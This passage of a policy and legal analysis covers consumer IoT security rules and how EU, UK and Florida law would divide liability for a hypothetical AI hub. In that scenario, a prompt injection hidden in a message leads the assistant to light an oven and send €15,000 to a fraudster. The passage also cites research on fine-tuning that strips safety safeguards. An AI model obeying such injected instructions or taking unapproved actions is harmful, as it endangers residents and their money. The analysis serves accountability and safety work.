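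The comparison understates the law's apparent effect, though, because the sample changed. In 2023 Copper Horse enlarged its list from 332 companies to 446, and the share with policies dipped because many of the newcomers were little-known brands without them. If the share in the larger sample had risen from 24.0% in 2023 at the old rate of 4.3 points a year, it would have reached only 32.6% in 2025, almost eight points below the actual figure.

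The extra adoption since 2023 is between one and eight points, depending on the baseline. The higher estimate is fragile because it starts from a single unusually low year. Copper Horse also made at least one mistake in that year's count, missing an existing policy at Dyson.

Almost all the extra growth came between the 2023 and 2024 counts, when the share rose by 11.6 points, the largest increase in the series. It rose by another 4.9 points in 2025. A deadline would produce this pattern if the companies willing to comply did so around April 2024 and the rest carried on as before.

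The set of companies behind the 2025 figure also changed a lot. Copper Horse removed 35 that had closed, stopped selling connected devices or lost their websites. Judging by the totals, almost none of them had a policy. It added 68 new companies, 16 of which had one. Among the 423 companies in both counts, 24 adopted a policy and five lost one. New brands keep arriving without a policy, more than a year after British law made one compulsory for consumer products sold in Britain.

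### Signs that point to the British law

A general trend towards better security would lead more companies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to say when a researcher can expect a reply, which the British law requires. Copper Horse checks for this separately and has found a much sharper change in it than in the publication of policies.

In 2023, 42 of the 446 manufacturers (9.4%) had a policy with some information on response times. This rose to 97 of 458 (21.2%) in 2024 and 136 of 491 (27.7%) in 2025. Among manufacturers' policies, the share that mentioned response times rose from 39% in 2023 to 68% in 2025. International guidance also recommends stating response times, so the British law may not be the only cause, but it is the most obvious one.

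Some companies cited the law. In 2023, Casio had no way for researchers to report flaws, but it later published a page headed with the British act's initials. Hoover told British customers that, because of the same act, it would block new sign-ups to one of its appliance apps from 29 April 2024. Hoover's withdrawal of this feature is one of the few documented cases where the law changed a product.

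Between the 2023 and 2024 counts, the share of manufacturers with a policy rose by 21 points among those based in Europe, including the UK, and by about nine points among those based in North America and in Asia. The British law may explain some of this difference, because European companies are probably more likely to depend on British sales. But European companies also started from the lowest level, and the EU was completing its Cyber Resilience Act at the time, so part of their increase may have other causes.

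The British rules cover only consumer products, not connected equipment sold to businesses. Of the 48 companies that Copper Horse tracks in the business market, 42 had a policy in 2023 and 44 had one in 2024 and 2025. They reached about 90% without this law, presumably because corporate customers, unlike most households, ask about security before they buy. These companies can't serve as a control group because they had little room left to improve.

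### Department stores and online marketplaces

Copper Horse also looks at what shoppers are likely to buy. It takes the most popular connected products at a few large retailers and checks whether their makers have a policy. The table follows the same retailers through all three years. (The headline British figures for 2024 and 2025 include three more shops, which I have left out.)

| Retailers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
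|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Amazon UK, Currys, John Lewis | 23 of 41 (56%) | 31 of 45 (69%) | 39 of 45 (87%) |
| EU: five retailers in four countries and online | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US: Best Buy, Target, Walmart | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The British shops started level with the European ones and gained 13 points in the year the law took effect, compared with five in the EU and seven in the US. This is consistent with the law having worked, but the samples are so small that differences of six or eight points could easily arise by chance.

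The 2025 figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because the researchers looked at no more than 15 manufacturers per retailer. In 2024 they had looked at 29 at Walmart. Limiting the list to the best sellers removes obscure brands, which probably explains much of the jump in the American figures.

Some of the American increase may be real, and the British law may even have caused it. A global brand that wrote a policy for its British customers would raise the American figure too. If that happened, comparing the two countries understates the law's effect.

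Marketplaces lag behind shops that choose their own stock. In 2025 all 15 manufacturers sampled at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with nine of 15 at Amazon UK, up from three of 14 in 2023. A department store can ask each supplier for its statement of compliance before ordering, and the British law makes the store answerable for what it sells, whereas a marketplace lists goods from thousands of sellers, many of them abroad.

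The difference matters because 88% of the 416 brands DSIT mapped sold through at least one online marketplace, while 45% sold through physical shops such as Currys. On Walmart's website, Copper Horse found a vehicle tracker with no brand and another connected product whose brand seemed to sell only trousers. A buyer of either would be in the same position as the BBC when it tried to trace the maker of the talking toy.

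Panesar and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem may lie mostly with this "long tail" of obscure makers, which could account for a small share of sales, but they have no sales figures to confirm this. Shoppers at large stores may therefore be better protected than the 40.53% figure suggests.

### Policies that don't work

Casio's new reporting page linked to an online form that nobody outside the company could open because its permissions were set wrongly. Casio still counted as a pass in the 2024 figures. Citizen's smartwatch policy covered only the watch's app and prohibited researchers from testing anything else. Tefal printed its policy's web address in product manuals, but the link was dead by 2025.

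A working form for reporting flaws still needs someone to read the reports. HackerOne, which manages flaw reports for other companies, publishes how often its clients respond within the times it recommends. The exercise company Peloton did so 11% of the time and the barbecue maker Weber 33%. A low rate doesn't prove neglect, because some flaws, especially in hardware, take a long time to investigate.

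Panesar and colleagues also noticed that several new policies were in the legal section of a website or could be found only through a search engine. A company that wanted reports from security researchers would put the policy where they usually look, so these companies may have wanted mainly to satisfy a regulator.

Evidence about the devices themselves is much thinner. Before the law, hackers in a 2022 study for the consumer group Which? broke into dozens of connected devices, including a doorbell and a baby monitor. This shows the rules addressed a real problem, but one round of tests can't show whether device security has improved since.

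SafeShark, a British company that tests connected products, judged 92 of 124 products (74%) non-compliant. SafeShark sells testing, so it benefits from a high failure rate. The rate would also depend on how it chose the products and whether it treated a missing document as seriously as a shared password. A single count can't show whether manufacturers changed what they do. The failures would be more serious if they were found after April 2024, when manufacturers' duty to comply began.

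The United States, unlike the UK, has no general federal rule that makers must publish a support period. In November 2024, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that the web pages of nearly 89% of the 184 connected products they reviewed didn't say how long the manufacturer would supply software updates. In DSIT's website check, researchers found no clear support period for 49% of manufacturers selling in the UK.

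The British law didn't cause the 40-point gap, because it hadn't yet taken effect when DSIT's researchers did their check. The methods also differed, since the American team examined individual product pages and the British team searched whole company websites. Repeating both checks now with one method would be an inexpensive test of the support-period rule.

California's password law is harder to study from outside because a researcher would have to buy and inspect devices from before and after it took effect in 2020. Australia's rules and the EU's radio equipment rules are too new to have a comparable record.

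### Enforcement without fines

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) had published no fines under the British rules by the end of March 2026. Its lists of formal actions, which begin before the law took effect, also contain no compliance, stop or recall notices under it.

OPSS does use formal powers elsewhere. In 2024 it ordered recalls of many life jackets sold online, and that November a court fined the yacht builder Sunseeker £240,000 in a case OPSS lists under its timber rules. Its published actions for mid-2025 mainly concern glass, plywood and dangerous toys, and its list for the following half-year is similar. These lists leave out advice and informal pressure, so they don't show that OPSS did nothing about connected products.

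According to OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26*, its staff completed more than 100 assessments of connected products that year and checked the disclosure policies of more than 200 manufacturers. They bought thermostats, locks, smart plugs and children's technology to test. When they found breaches, they helped companies fix them. The office describes the year's work as "building evidence for future enforcement", and the law firm CMS calls its approach so far proportionate and pragmatic.

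OPSS says it now has a clearer baseline of compliance, but the report doesn't give the share of products that failed. By contrast, after inspecting 28 makers of heat-soaked toughened glass, OPSS announced that none could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance and that it had served nine prohibition notices. A similar figure for connected products would be more useful than the survey of 33 companies, because inspectors can choose whom to check and companies can't decline as easily.

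DSIT mapped 1,024 connected products on sale in the UK and knew its list was incomplete, so 100 assessments a year cover at most a tenth of the market. A manufacturer may reasonably expect to go years without an inspection.

The rules can still be useful because they cost so little to follow. Suppose a company can write a disclosure policy and set up a mailbox for £5,000. Even if it expects a fine of only £100,000, far below the legal maximum, complying saves money once the chance of a fine exceeds 5%. It may also need the policy to sell through John Lewis. The threat of enforcement would have to be much more credible before a £2m measure, like the one in the earlier hub example, saved the company money.

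A remote chance of a fine and questions from retailers will have little influence on a seller with no British office, no brand to protect and no contract with a department store. This is also the kind of company that Copper Horse most often finds without a policy.

### Are fewer devices falling to attackers?

The password rule is meant to prevent a well-known kind of attack. The Mirai malware of 2016 infected about 600,000 devices at its peak by trying a short list of common factory logins. According to Kaspersky, a security company cited by DSIT, guessing weak passwords and exploiting flaws in network services are the two most common ways to infect connected devices.

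Recent botnets (networks of hijacked devices under one attacker's control) are larger. In July 2025, Google said the BadBox 2.0 botnet had infected more than ten million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and similar gadgets running unofficial versions of Android. Later that year, the internet company Cloudflare estimated that the Aisuru botnet controlled between one and four million devices. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient put the Kimwolf botnet at more than two million, many of them also Android TV boxes.

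These numbers don't show that the laws failed, because each company counts differently, the world has many more connected devices than in 2016, and most of the infected devices are in countries without such laws. How the infections happened is more informative. Criminals had put malware on some of the BadBox devices before anyone bought them, and many Kimwolf victims had left open a maintenance connection that required no login. A rule against shared passwords does little to prevent either kind of infection.

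A product's age also matters. The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals were taking over old routers whose makers no longer supplied updates, then selling access to them. Longer support would help protect such routers, but the British rule doesn't require it. But American and allied agencies said in September 2024 that many of the devices in a Chinese-run botnet of more than 260,000 were probably still receiving support.

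A law about new products also takes years to affect the devices in people's homes. If households replace their devices evenly over eight years, only about a third of those in use in December 2026 will have been bought after April 2024. Even if every new device were immune and every old one as vulnerable as before, infections in Britain would have fallen by only about a third by then. With partial compliance and a rule that stops only some attacks, the fall would be much smaller, and normal yearly changes in criminal activity could hide it.

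### A study that could isolate the effect

Australia's law allows a better test of whether manufacturers changed their products than Britain's does, because it covers only products manufactured on or after 4 March 2026. The British law also applied to units already in warehouses. A laboratory could buy the same models of camera, lock and speaker in Australia, built in the months before and after that date, and do the same in a country without such rules. If unique passwords became more common only in the newer Australian units, the law would be by far the most likely reason.

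The testers should examine each device as it left the factory, before it connects to the internet, because a later update could change old and new units alike. They should not know where or when a unit was made. If some manufacturers changed their devices before the cut-off, the jump there would look smaller than the law's full effect, so the laboratory would also need some units made well before the law.

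Such a study needs many more products than the existing checks covered. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, a researcher needs almost 400 products in each group, and comparing changes between two countries takes more. Copper Horse's retailer samples have between 41 and 75 products. Weighting the results by sales would show whether the improvement reached the devices people buy.

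Measuring attacks would be the hardest part. Researchers would have to match infected devices to their model and month of manufacture, then compare infections per thousand units made before and after the cut-off. Internet scans usually can't detect devices behind a home router, so researchers would need manufacturers' own records, with safeguards for the owners' privacy.

Britain could measure the effect of inspections separately from the effect of the law. OPSS already checks about 200 disclosure policies a year. If it chose those companies at random from a longer list, it could compare them with the rest of the list a year later. The law applies to both groups, so the difference between them would show what the checks add.

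It is already difficult to measure how manufacturers secured devices before the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, because they have been preparing for it since its adoption in October 2024. Researchers could still buy unopened devices from 2022 or 2023, which keep their original software and passwords.

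## How would each regime divide responsibility among developer, integrator and deployer?

If every unit of a camera has the same password, an inspector can fine the manufacturer, which chose the password. The hub fire, however, followed from choices by several companies. The integrator let the assistant switch on an oven without asking the resident, and the developer supplied a model that sometimes obeys text hidden in a message. If the hub was in a care home, the home had also chosen to install it.

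### Whom can the resident sue under the EU directive?

The integrator is the obvious company for the resident to sue. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and anyone who puts their own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if another company designed and built it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective. The resident would use that rule to sue the model's developer.

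Many connected products come from makers outside the EU. For these products, the importer and the maker's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If there is neither, the resident can sue the *fulfilment service provider*, a company that does at least two of four jobs (storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product) without owning it. Suppose a parent in Lyon buys a talking bear from a maker in Singapore that has no importer or representative in the EU. If a warehouse company in the Netherlands stores and dispatches the bears, the parent can sue that company, even though the company knows nothing about the model inside.

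A shop is liable only if the buyer can't identify any of these companies in the EU, asks the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. This rule would help a family that bought a toy like the one the BBC tested, whose maker reporters couldn't trace. The same rule covers online marketplaces only if they present the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace, or a trader under its authority, was supplying it.

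The resident has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. Households seldom know which developer's model answered a request, so the three years may start later for a claim against the developer than for one against the integrator.

The directive does not list deployers among the liable parties, so a care home that only uses the hub is not liable under it. The home can still be liable for negligence under national law. However, the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a chain of care homes that builds its own assistant on a rented model could be strictly liable to its residents.

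### Dividing €385,000

The directive covers €385,000 of the resident's €400,000 loss, excluding the €15,000 that went to the fraudster. If the integrator and the developer are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the resident can claim the full €385,000 from either.

The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other. The directive leaves each company's share to national law. Under German law, for example, the shares have traditionally depended mainly on which company did more to cause the damage. If a court sets the developer's share at 40%, the developer ends up paying €154,000 and the integrator €231,000.

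Neither the care home's carelessness nor the hidden message sender's actions reduce what the companies owe the resident. If the home ignored complaints that the assistant was behaving strangely, the integrator would still owe an injured resident the full amount and would have to pursue the home under national law.

An integrator can waive its right of recourse by contract if the software supplier is small. "Small" means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10m in annual turnover or assets, counting linked companies. This test applies at the time the supplier first puts the software on the market, so a start-up that later grows large keeps the protection for its early versions.

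Lawmakers made the exception to protect innovation by small software firms, and reasoned that the integrator is liable for the whole product anyway, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the September 2024 text of the same law. The agreement binds only the integrator, so the resident can still sue the small supplier for the full damages.

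| Situation | Integrator finally pays | Developer finally pays | Resident goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are liable, and a court sets the developer's share at 40% | €231,000 | €154,000 | €0 |
| Only the integrator is liable | €385,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Both are liable, but the developer is small, the integrator gave up recourse, and the resident sues the integrator | €385,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Both are liable, and the integrator has no money | €0 | €385,000 | €0 |
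| Only the integrator is liable, and it has no money | €0 | €0 | €385,000 |

The table does not include the €15,000. If the integrator is solvent, a resident has little reason to care whether the developer is also liable. The developer's liability matters most to the two companies and to customers of a bankrupt integrator.

### Is a rented model a component?

The developer could argue that it supplied no component. It runs a service on its own computers, sells the same service to thousands of companies and did no work on the hub. The directive doesn't apply to services as such. Its recitals name "AI system providers" among the manufacturers of software, but the AI Act distinguishes an AI system from the general-purpose model it is built on.

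The resident has good answers to this. The directive's definition of a component includes related services, which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of a voice-assistant service that lets people control products by speaking, much like the hub. Software is a product even when people use it through the cloud, and the recitals list AI systems as one example of software. They exclude internet access from related services because a manufacturer can't control it, but the integrator chose this model and built the hub around it.

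The developer might reply that the voice-assistant service belongs to the integrator, who only used the model to create it. The model would then be a component of a component. The definition of a component seems wide enough to include this, since it covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. The resident would probably win this argument, but no court has ruled on it yet.

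### Is the model defective if the integrator gave it too much power?

The developer's better defence is Article 11, under which a component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. The developer would point out that its model only produced text. The integrator connected that text to a heating element and left out an approval step. The same model could have followed the same message in a recipe app without harming anyone.

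On the other side, a court deciding whether a model is defective must consider its foreseeable use, and developers advertise their models for operating tools and devices. If a developer sells a model for that purpose, users can reasonably expect it not to follow instructions from strangers. Under the recitals, warnings in the developer's documentation can't make an otherwise defective model safe.

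An expert could test the argument by putting competing models into the same hub. If the hidden message works 4% of the time with the developer's model and 3% to 5% of the time with its rivals, the choice of model made little difference and the hub's design explains the fire. If the message works only 0.1% of the time with the rivals, the resident could blame the developer's model much more easily, although a better rival doesn't by itself prove a defect.

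The developer is most exposed when its update causes the problem. If the hub passed the integrator's tests with the old model, and an update then raised the success rate from 0.1% to 4%, the developer would struggle to blame the hub's design, which had worked until then. The integrator would still be liable to the resident because it had agreed to the updates, but it would have a strong claim for recourse against the developer.

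In Britain, strict liability probably doesn't apply to the developer of a rented model, so the integrator would be liable for the whole €380,000 that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers.

### What each company could foresee and control

Negligence law has no list of liable companies. A court looks at what each defendant could foresee and what it could reasonably have done.

The integrator is in the worst position on both counts. It knew that the hub read strangers' messages and operated an oven, and it could have tested the combination. Under the invented figures used earlier, leaving out an approval step easily fails Hand's test.

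The developer knows more than the integrator about how often its model obeys hidden text, but less about what each product can do. However, when an integrator uses a model over the internet to operate devices, it normally sends the developer a description of the available tools with each request. If one of those tools can light an oven, the developer's servers receive that information, even if no employee ever looks at it. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would check those descriptions for dangerous tools.

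Hand's formula supports putting some of the burden on the developer, because an improvement to the model protects every product that uses it and so may cost very little per product. American courts often let a component supplier rely on a knowledgeable manufacturer to act on a warning, so a developer that clearly told integrators to require approval for dangerous actions would be in a strong position. Its position would be weak if it had advertised the model as safe to run unattended.

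A deployer controls the setting in which the product is used. A care home, for example, knows that some residents have dementia, which rooms have ovens, and whether staff have reported odd behaviour. It can quickly disconnect the oven. It can't be expected to study the model's weights, so it would usually be at fault for ignoring a warning, skipping an update or using the hub in a way the instructions ruled out.

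### How Florida divides the bill

American states differ on whether a company at fault must also pay another company's share of the damages. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 2006. The jury assigns each party a percentage of fault, and each defendant pays only that percentage of the damages. This applies to both negligence and product liability claims.

Suppose that a hub in a Florida care home lights the oven because the assistant misheard a remark, with no attacker involved. The resident proves €380,000 in injury and property damage, and the jury sets these shares:

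- The integrator is 60% at fault and owes €228,000.
- The developer is 25% at fault and owes €95,000.
- The care home is 15% at fault and owes €57,000.

If the integrator is bankrupt, the resident receives €152,000 and can't collect the rest from the other two. Under the EU directive, a liable developer would have had to pay in full. Florida also reduces the award by the claimant's own share of fault, and since 2023 a claimant who is more than 50% at fault in a negligence case has generally received nothing.

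Florida juries can assign fault to someone who isn't a defendant, as the state's supreme court held in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), but the defendant has to prove that person's fault. This rule reduced what Tesla owed the claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The jury put the compensation at about $129 million and assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, who had settled separately. Tesla's one-third share was about $43 million before punitive damages.

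Dividing responsibility is more complicated when an attacker is involved. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a customer in a Walmart car park. The Florida Supreme Court refused to let the store and the property's owner reduce what they owed by assigning part of the fault to the gunman, because they were at fault for failing to protect customers from such a crime. On that reasoning, the hub's integrator couldn't reduce what it owed by blaming the sender of the hidden message.

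Under a 2023 Florida statute, when a visitor sues the operator of a commercial property over a third party's crime, the jury must consider the fault of everyone who contributed, including the criminal. A care home might therefore reduce its share of liability by blaming the attacker, which the integrator couldn't do. It is uncertain how a court would combine this rule with the one for the integrator if both were defendants in the same trial.

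England keeps joint and several liability for careless defendants who cause the same damage. The resident could collect the full €380,000 from the care home alone, even if the home was only slightly to blame. The home could then ask a court to order the others to contribute a fair share.

### When a deployer's chatbot is wrong

The best-known decision on a deployer's liability for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the site, which stated that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but Air Canada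 refused.

Air Canada argued, in the tribunal's paraphrase, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

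Moffatt's loss was purely economic, which people usually can't recover in negligence, but courts make an exception for careless statements that a customer reasonably relies on. The exception helps people misinformed by a bank's or an airline's chatbot. It probably wouldn't help the hub's owner recover the €15,000, because the assistant sent that money without telling the owner anything.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts. Moffatt didn't sue whoever supplied the chatbot's software, so the tribunal had no reason to consider how a deployer and a supplier should share a loss. The case does show why a claimant may not need to understand the supply chain, since Moffatt had a contract with Air Canada and could sue the airline directly.

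### The integrator's duty to check components

Design-duty statutes mostly put the burden on one company. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, that company is the manufacturer, so the hub's integrator has to make sure that components from other companies don't compromise the hub's security. The recitals suggest four kinds of check, and most of them suit ordinary software better than a language model:

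- **Looking for the CE mark.** A rented model probably won't have one, since it usually isn't a product under the act.
- **Reading the update history.** Frequent updates are a good sign in a video decoder. In a model, each update may also change behaviour that the integrator has already tested.
- **Searching vulnerability databases.** These list specific flaws in named products, and a general tendency to obey hidden text doesn't fit that format well.
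- **Running extra security tests.** For a language model this is the check that matters, and it is also the most expensive.

The duty continues after the sale and covers every component of the hub. If the integrator writes a fix for someone else's component, it must share that fix with the component's maker.

Importers and shops have lighter duties. An importer must confirm that the manufacturer carried out the required assessment, and a shop must check for the CE mark and the accompanying documents. Both must stop selling a product if they have reason to think it is insecure. For ten years after a delivery, every company in the chain must tell the authorities who supplied it if they ask. A regulator could therefore trace an unbranded toy back through its suppliers, which the BBC's reporters had no power to do.

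A deployer, like the developer of a rented model, usually has no duties under the act. Merely using the hub doesn't create any.

### When another company takes over the role

A company that puts its name on a product or changes it can become legally responsible for it, even if it didn't design it. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act and Article 25 of the AI Act have similar rules, though the AI Act's rule applies only to high-risk systems.

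| What happens to the hub | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, if the result is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop sells it under the shop's own brand | The shop is liable as a manufacturer, along with the original maker | The shop takes on a manufacturer's duties | The shop becomes the provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| A reseller makes a substantial modification and sells it on | The reseller is liable, except for damage from parts it didn't change | The reseller has a manufacturer's duties for the changed part, or for the whole hub if the change affects its overall security | The reseller becomes the provider |
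| A care home makes the same modification for its own rooms | The home is probably liable as a manufacturer | The home has no manufacturer's duties, because it doesn't supply the hub to anyone | The home becomes the provider |
| A care home uses the ordinary assistant to infer residents' moods from their voices | The home probably isn't liable, because it hasn't modified the hub | The home has no manufacturer's duties | The home becomes the provider, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose |

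The Cyber Resilience Act and the directive treat the care home's own modification differently because they have different aims. The Act regulates what companies sell, so it does not cover a change to a hub that stays in one building. The directive provides compensation for injured people, and a modified hub can injure a resident whether or not anyone sells it.

Stanislavova reports that under the Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, modules of a product count as products in their own right if customers can buy or subscribe to them separately. If the hub's assistant is an optional subscription, its seller may therefore need to assess it separately from the hub. A developer that sold such a subscription directly to households would be the assistant's manufacturer.

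### What developers must tell integrators

Whoever becomes the provider of a high-risk system needs information from the previous provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, requires the previous provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

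The earlier provider has no duty to help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The hub's integrator could avoid the duty simply by adding that sentence to its terms. A care home that used the hub to read moods anyway would have all the provider's duties and no right to the integrator's help.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies its model or other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The amending law made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

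An ordinary hub may never benefit from them. Under the same amendments, AI that serves only for convenience or user assistance is a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. The oven control might qualify on that ground. But the product must also need an outside assessment because of health and safety risks, and an assessment that concerns only the hub's use of radio frequencies doesn't count.

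Article 53 of the AI Act applies more widely, whether or not the final product is high-risk. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to give integrators documentation that explains a model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation covers, for example, the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and the technical means of connecting it to other software. The act doesn't expressly require developers to report how often hidden instructions succeed against the model, which is the figure the hub's integrator most needs.

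This documentation can also move responsibility from the developer to the integrator. Once the developer has listed prompt injection as a limitation, the integrator can no longer claim it didn't know about the risk, and the developer can show a court that it gave a warning. The resident has no right to the document under Article 53, but could ask a court to order its disclosure when suing either company.

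### Open weights and fine-tuning

An integrator that downloads a model's weights has more control over the model and fewer companies to share liability with. If the weights came from a volunteer project, which the Product Liability Directive exempts, the integrator is solely liable for the model's defects. The exemption doesn't reduce the resident's compensation as long as the integrator can pay.

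A company that releases weights to promote its paid services probably isn't exempt, but it can argue that the defect arose after release, when the integrator adapted the model. Open weights make that claim easier to check, because the original file still exists. An expert can put the unmodified model into an identical hub, send the same hidden message and compare how often each version obeys. If the rates are equal, the integrator's changes didn't cause the weakness. If the model was rented and the developer has since replaced it, nobody outside the developer could run this test.

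Even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They found that harmless training data could also weaken safeguards, though less. A toymaker that fine-tunes a model to sound like a bear could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

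The AI Act assigns responsibility for modified models quite differently. According to PYMNTS, the European Commission called this "a difficult question with potentially large economic implications" because so many organisations modify other companies' models. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) base the answer mainly on computing power. A company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

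Hardly any integrator will reach that threshold. The toymaker would have no duties as a model provider, although its bear might behave quite differently from the original model. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies a heavy burden, but it measures the size of the change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Strict liability partly makes up for this, since the toymaker is still the manufacturer of the bear.

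Open-weight developers also owe integrators less information. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* notes that models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some duties if they meet transparency conditions. The exemption covers the documentation for integrators, except for the most capable models. Article 25's rule on written agreements has no such exemption for general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a developer that posts its weights online to make an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on them, including companies it doesn't know about. Perhaps a detailed licence could serve as the agreement, but this is unclear from the article.

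A foundation that supports an open model as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act needs a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities. It doesn't have to provide the integrator with five years of updates. If the project stops, the integrator must repair or replace the model.

### Three roles under three regimes

The table assumes a hub that comes under the new EU rules.

| | Strict liability (EU) | Negligence | Design-duty statutes (EU) |
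|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable for up to €385,000 if the model is a defective component, unless it proves that the hub's design caused the defect | Liable if it failed to take reasonable care over a risk it could foresee; clear warnings to integrators help it | Owes integrators documentation under the AI Act; usually has no Cyber Resilience Act duties for a rented model |
| Integrator | Liable for up to €385,000 whenever the hub is defective, including when the model is the cause | The most exposed, because it chose the tools and could have required approval | Has most of the duties, including checks on components, and faces the fines |
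| Deployer | Not liable unless it builds, rebrands, imports or substantially modifies the product | Liable for ignoring warnings or unsafe conditions, and for careless statements by its chatbot | Has few duties, unless it turns the system to a high-risk use |

In most versions of the hub fire, somebody is responsible for the injury and the property damage. Nobody is clearly responsible in four situations.

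Neither the directive nor ordinary negligence law gives the resident a reliable claim for the stolen €15,000. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear such losses themselves.

Suppose the resident buys an assistant from one company and an oven from another, and links them through a common standard. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending certain brands, so the oven's maker isn't liable for the assistant's mistakes. The assistant's maker is liable only if the assistant is itself defective, and will argue that the oven should have refused to heat without someone present.

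A hub may divide its requests among several developers' models. If nobody recorded which model handled the request that night, the resident can't show which developer's model was at fault. The directive's recitals support presuming a defect in a product that lacks a logging function the law requires, although Article 10 mentions only requirements that protect against the damage in question. The presumption would help the resident's claim against the integrator, but it wouldn't identify the developer.

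If the integrator has gone bankrupt, the resident may have a valid claim and nobody to pay it. This can happen if the model came from volunteers, or if the model's developer proves that the hub's design was to blame. The directive lets member states compensate such victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to create one.

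## How do contracts and insurance change who pays in the end?

The law determines what the injured resident can claim and from whom, but the companies can agree between themselves who bears the loss. Most have done so long before any accident, because the integrator accepted the developer's standard terms when it signed up. The developer may therefore pay much less than €154,000, its 40% share of the hub claim.

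### What the standard terms contain

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit what either side can recover from the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and rule out claims for indirect losses. OpenAI's cap is the same, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The cap has exceptions, including gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Such caps seem to be normal. The anonymous site stateofai.pages.dev reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and credits the finding to the contract-data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, though it misstates Anthropic's cap.

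An *indemnity* is a promise to defend the other side, and pay the judgment, if an outsider sues. Developers mostly give one for copyright and similar claims. Anthropic's covers only those claims, and OpenAI's covers them when they concern a model's output, so neither would pay for a fire. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the customer loses the indemnity by ignoring safety features or by combining the output with products that OpenAI doesn't supply. Read literally, the second exception applies to nearly every toy and hub.

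Anthropic's customers make a broader promise in return. They must indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to banned uses or to the material they or their users send to the model, and the liability cap doesn't limit this duty. They must also judge whether the model's answers suit their product and need human review.

Each developer bans some uses. Google, for example, doesn't allow its models in products meant for minors, and OpenAI requires integrators to keep minors safe. Some also require particular safeguards. Microsoft's copyright indemnity for the OpenAI models it resells applies only if the customer uses filters and other listed measures.

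Integrators get little warning of changes to the model. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of new terms, but those terms don't promise notice of changes to a model's behaviour. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promised an email if an update materially reduced what the service could do. An update that makes a model easier to fool might not count as a material reduction. Integrators can often choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the developer retires it.

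Open-weight models usually come with even less protection for the integrator. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 supplies the models "as is" and requires the integrator to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but a small toymaker probably can't.

### Who pays for the hub fire

Suppose the integrator paid the developer €20,000 in the past year, and their contract has a mutual liability cap like Anthropic's. The resident sues the integrator and collects €385,000. The integrator then claims the developer's €154,000 share, but the cap limits its recovery to €20,000, so it bears the other €365,000.

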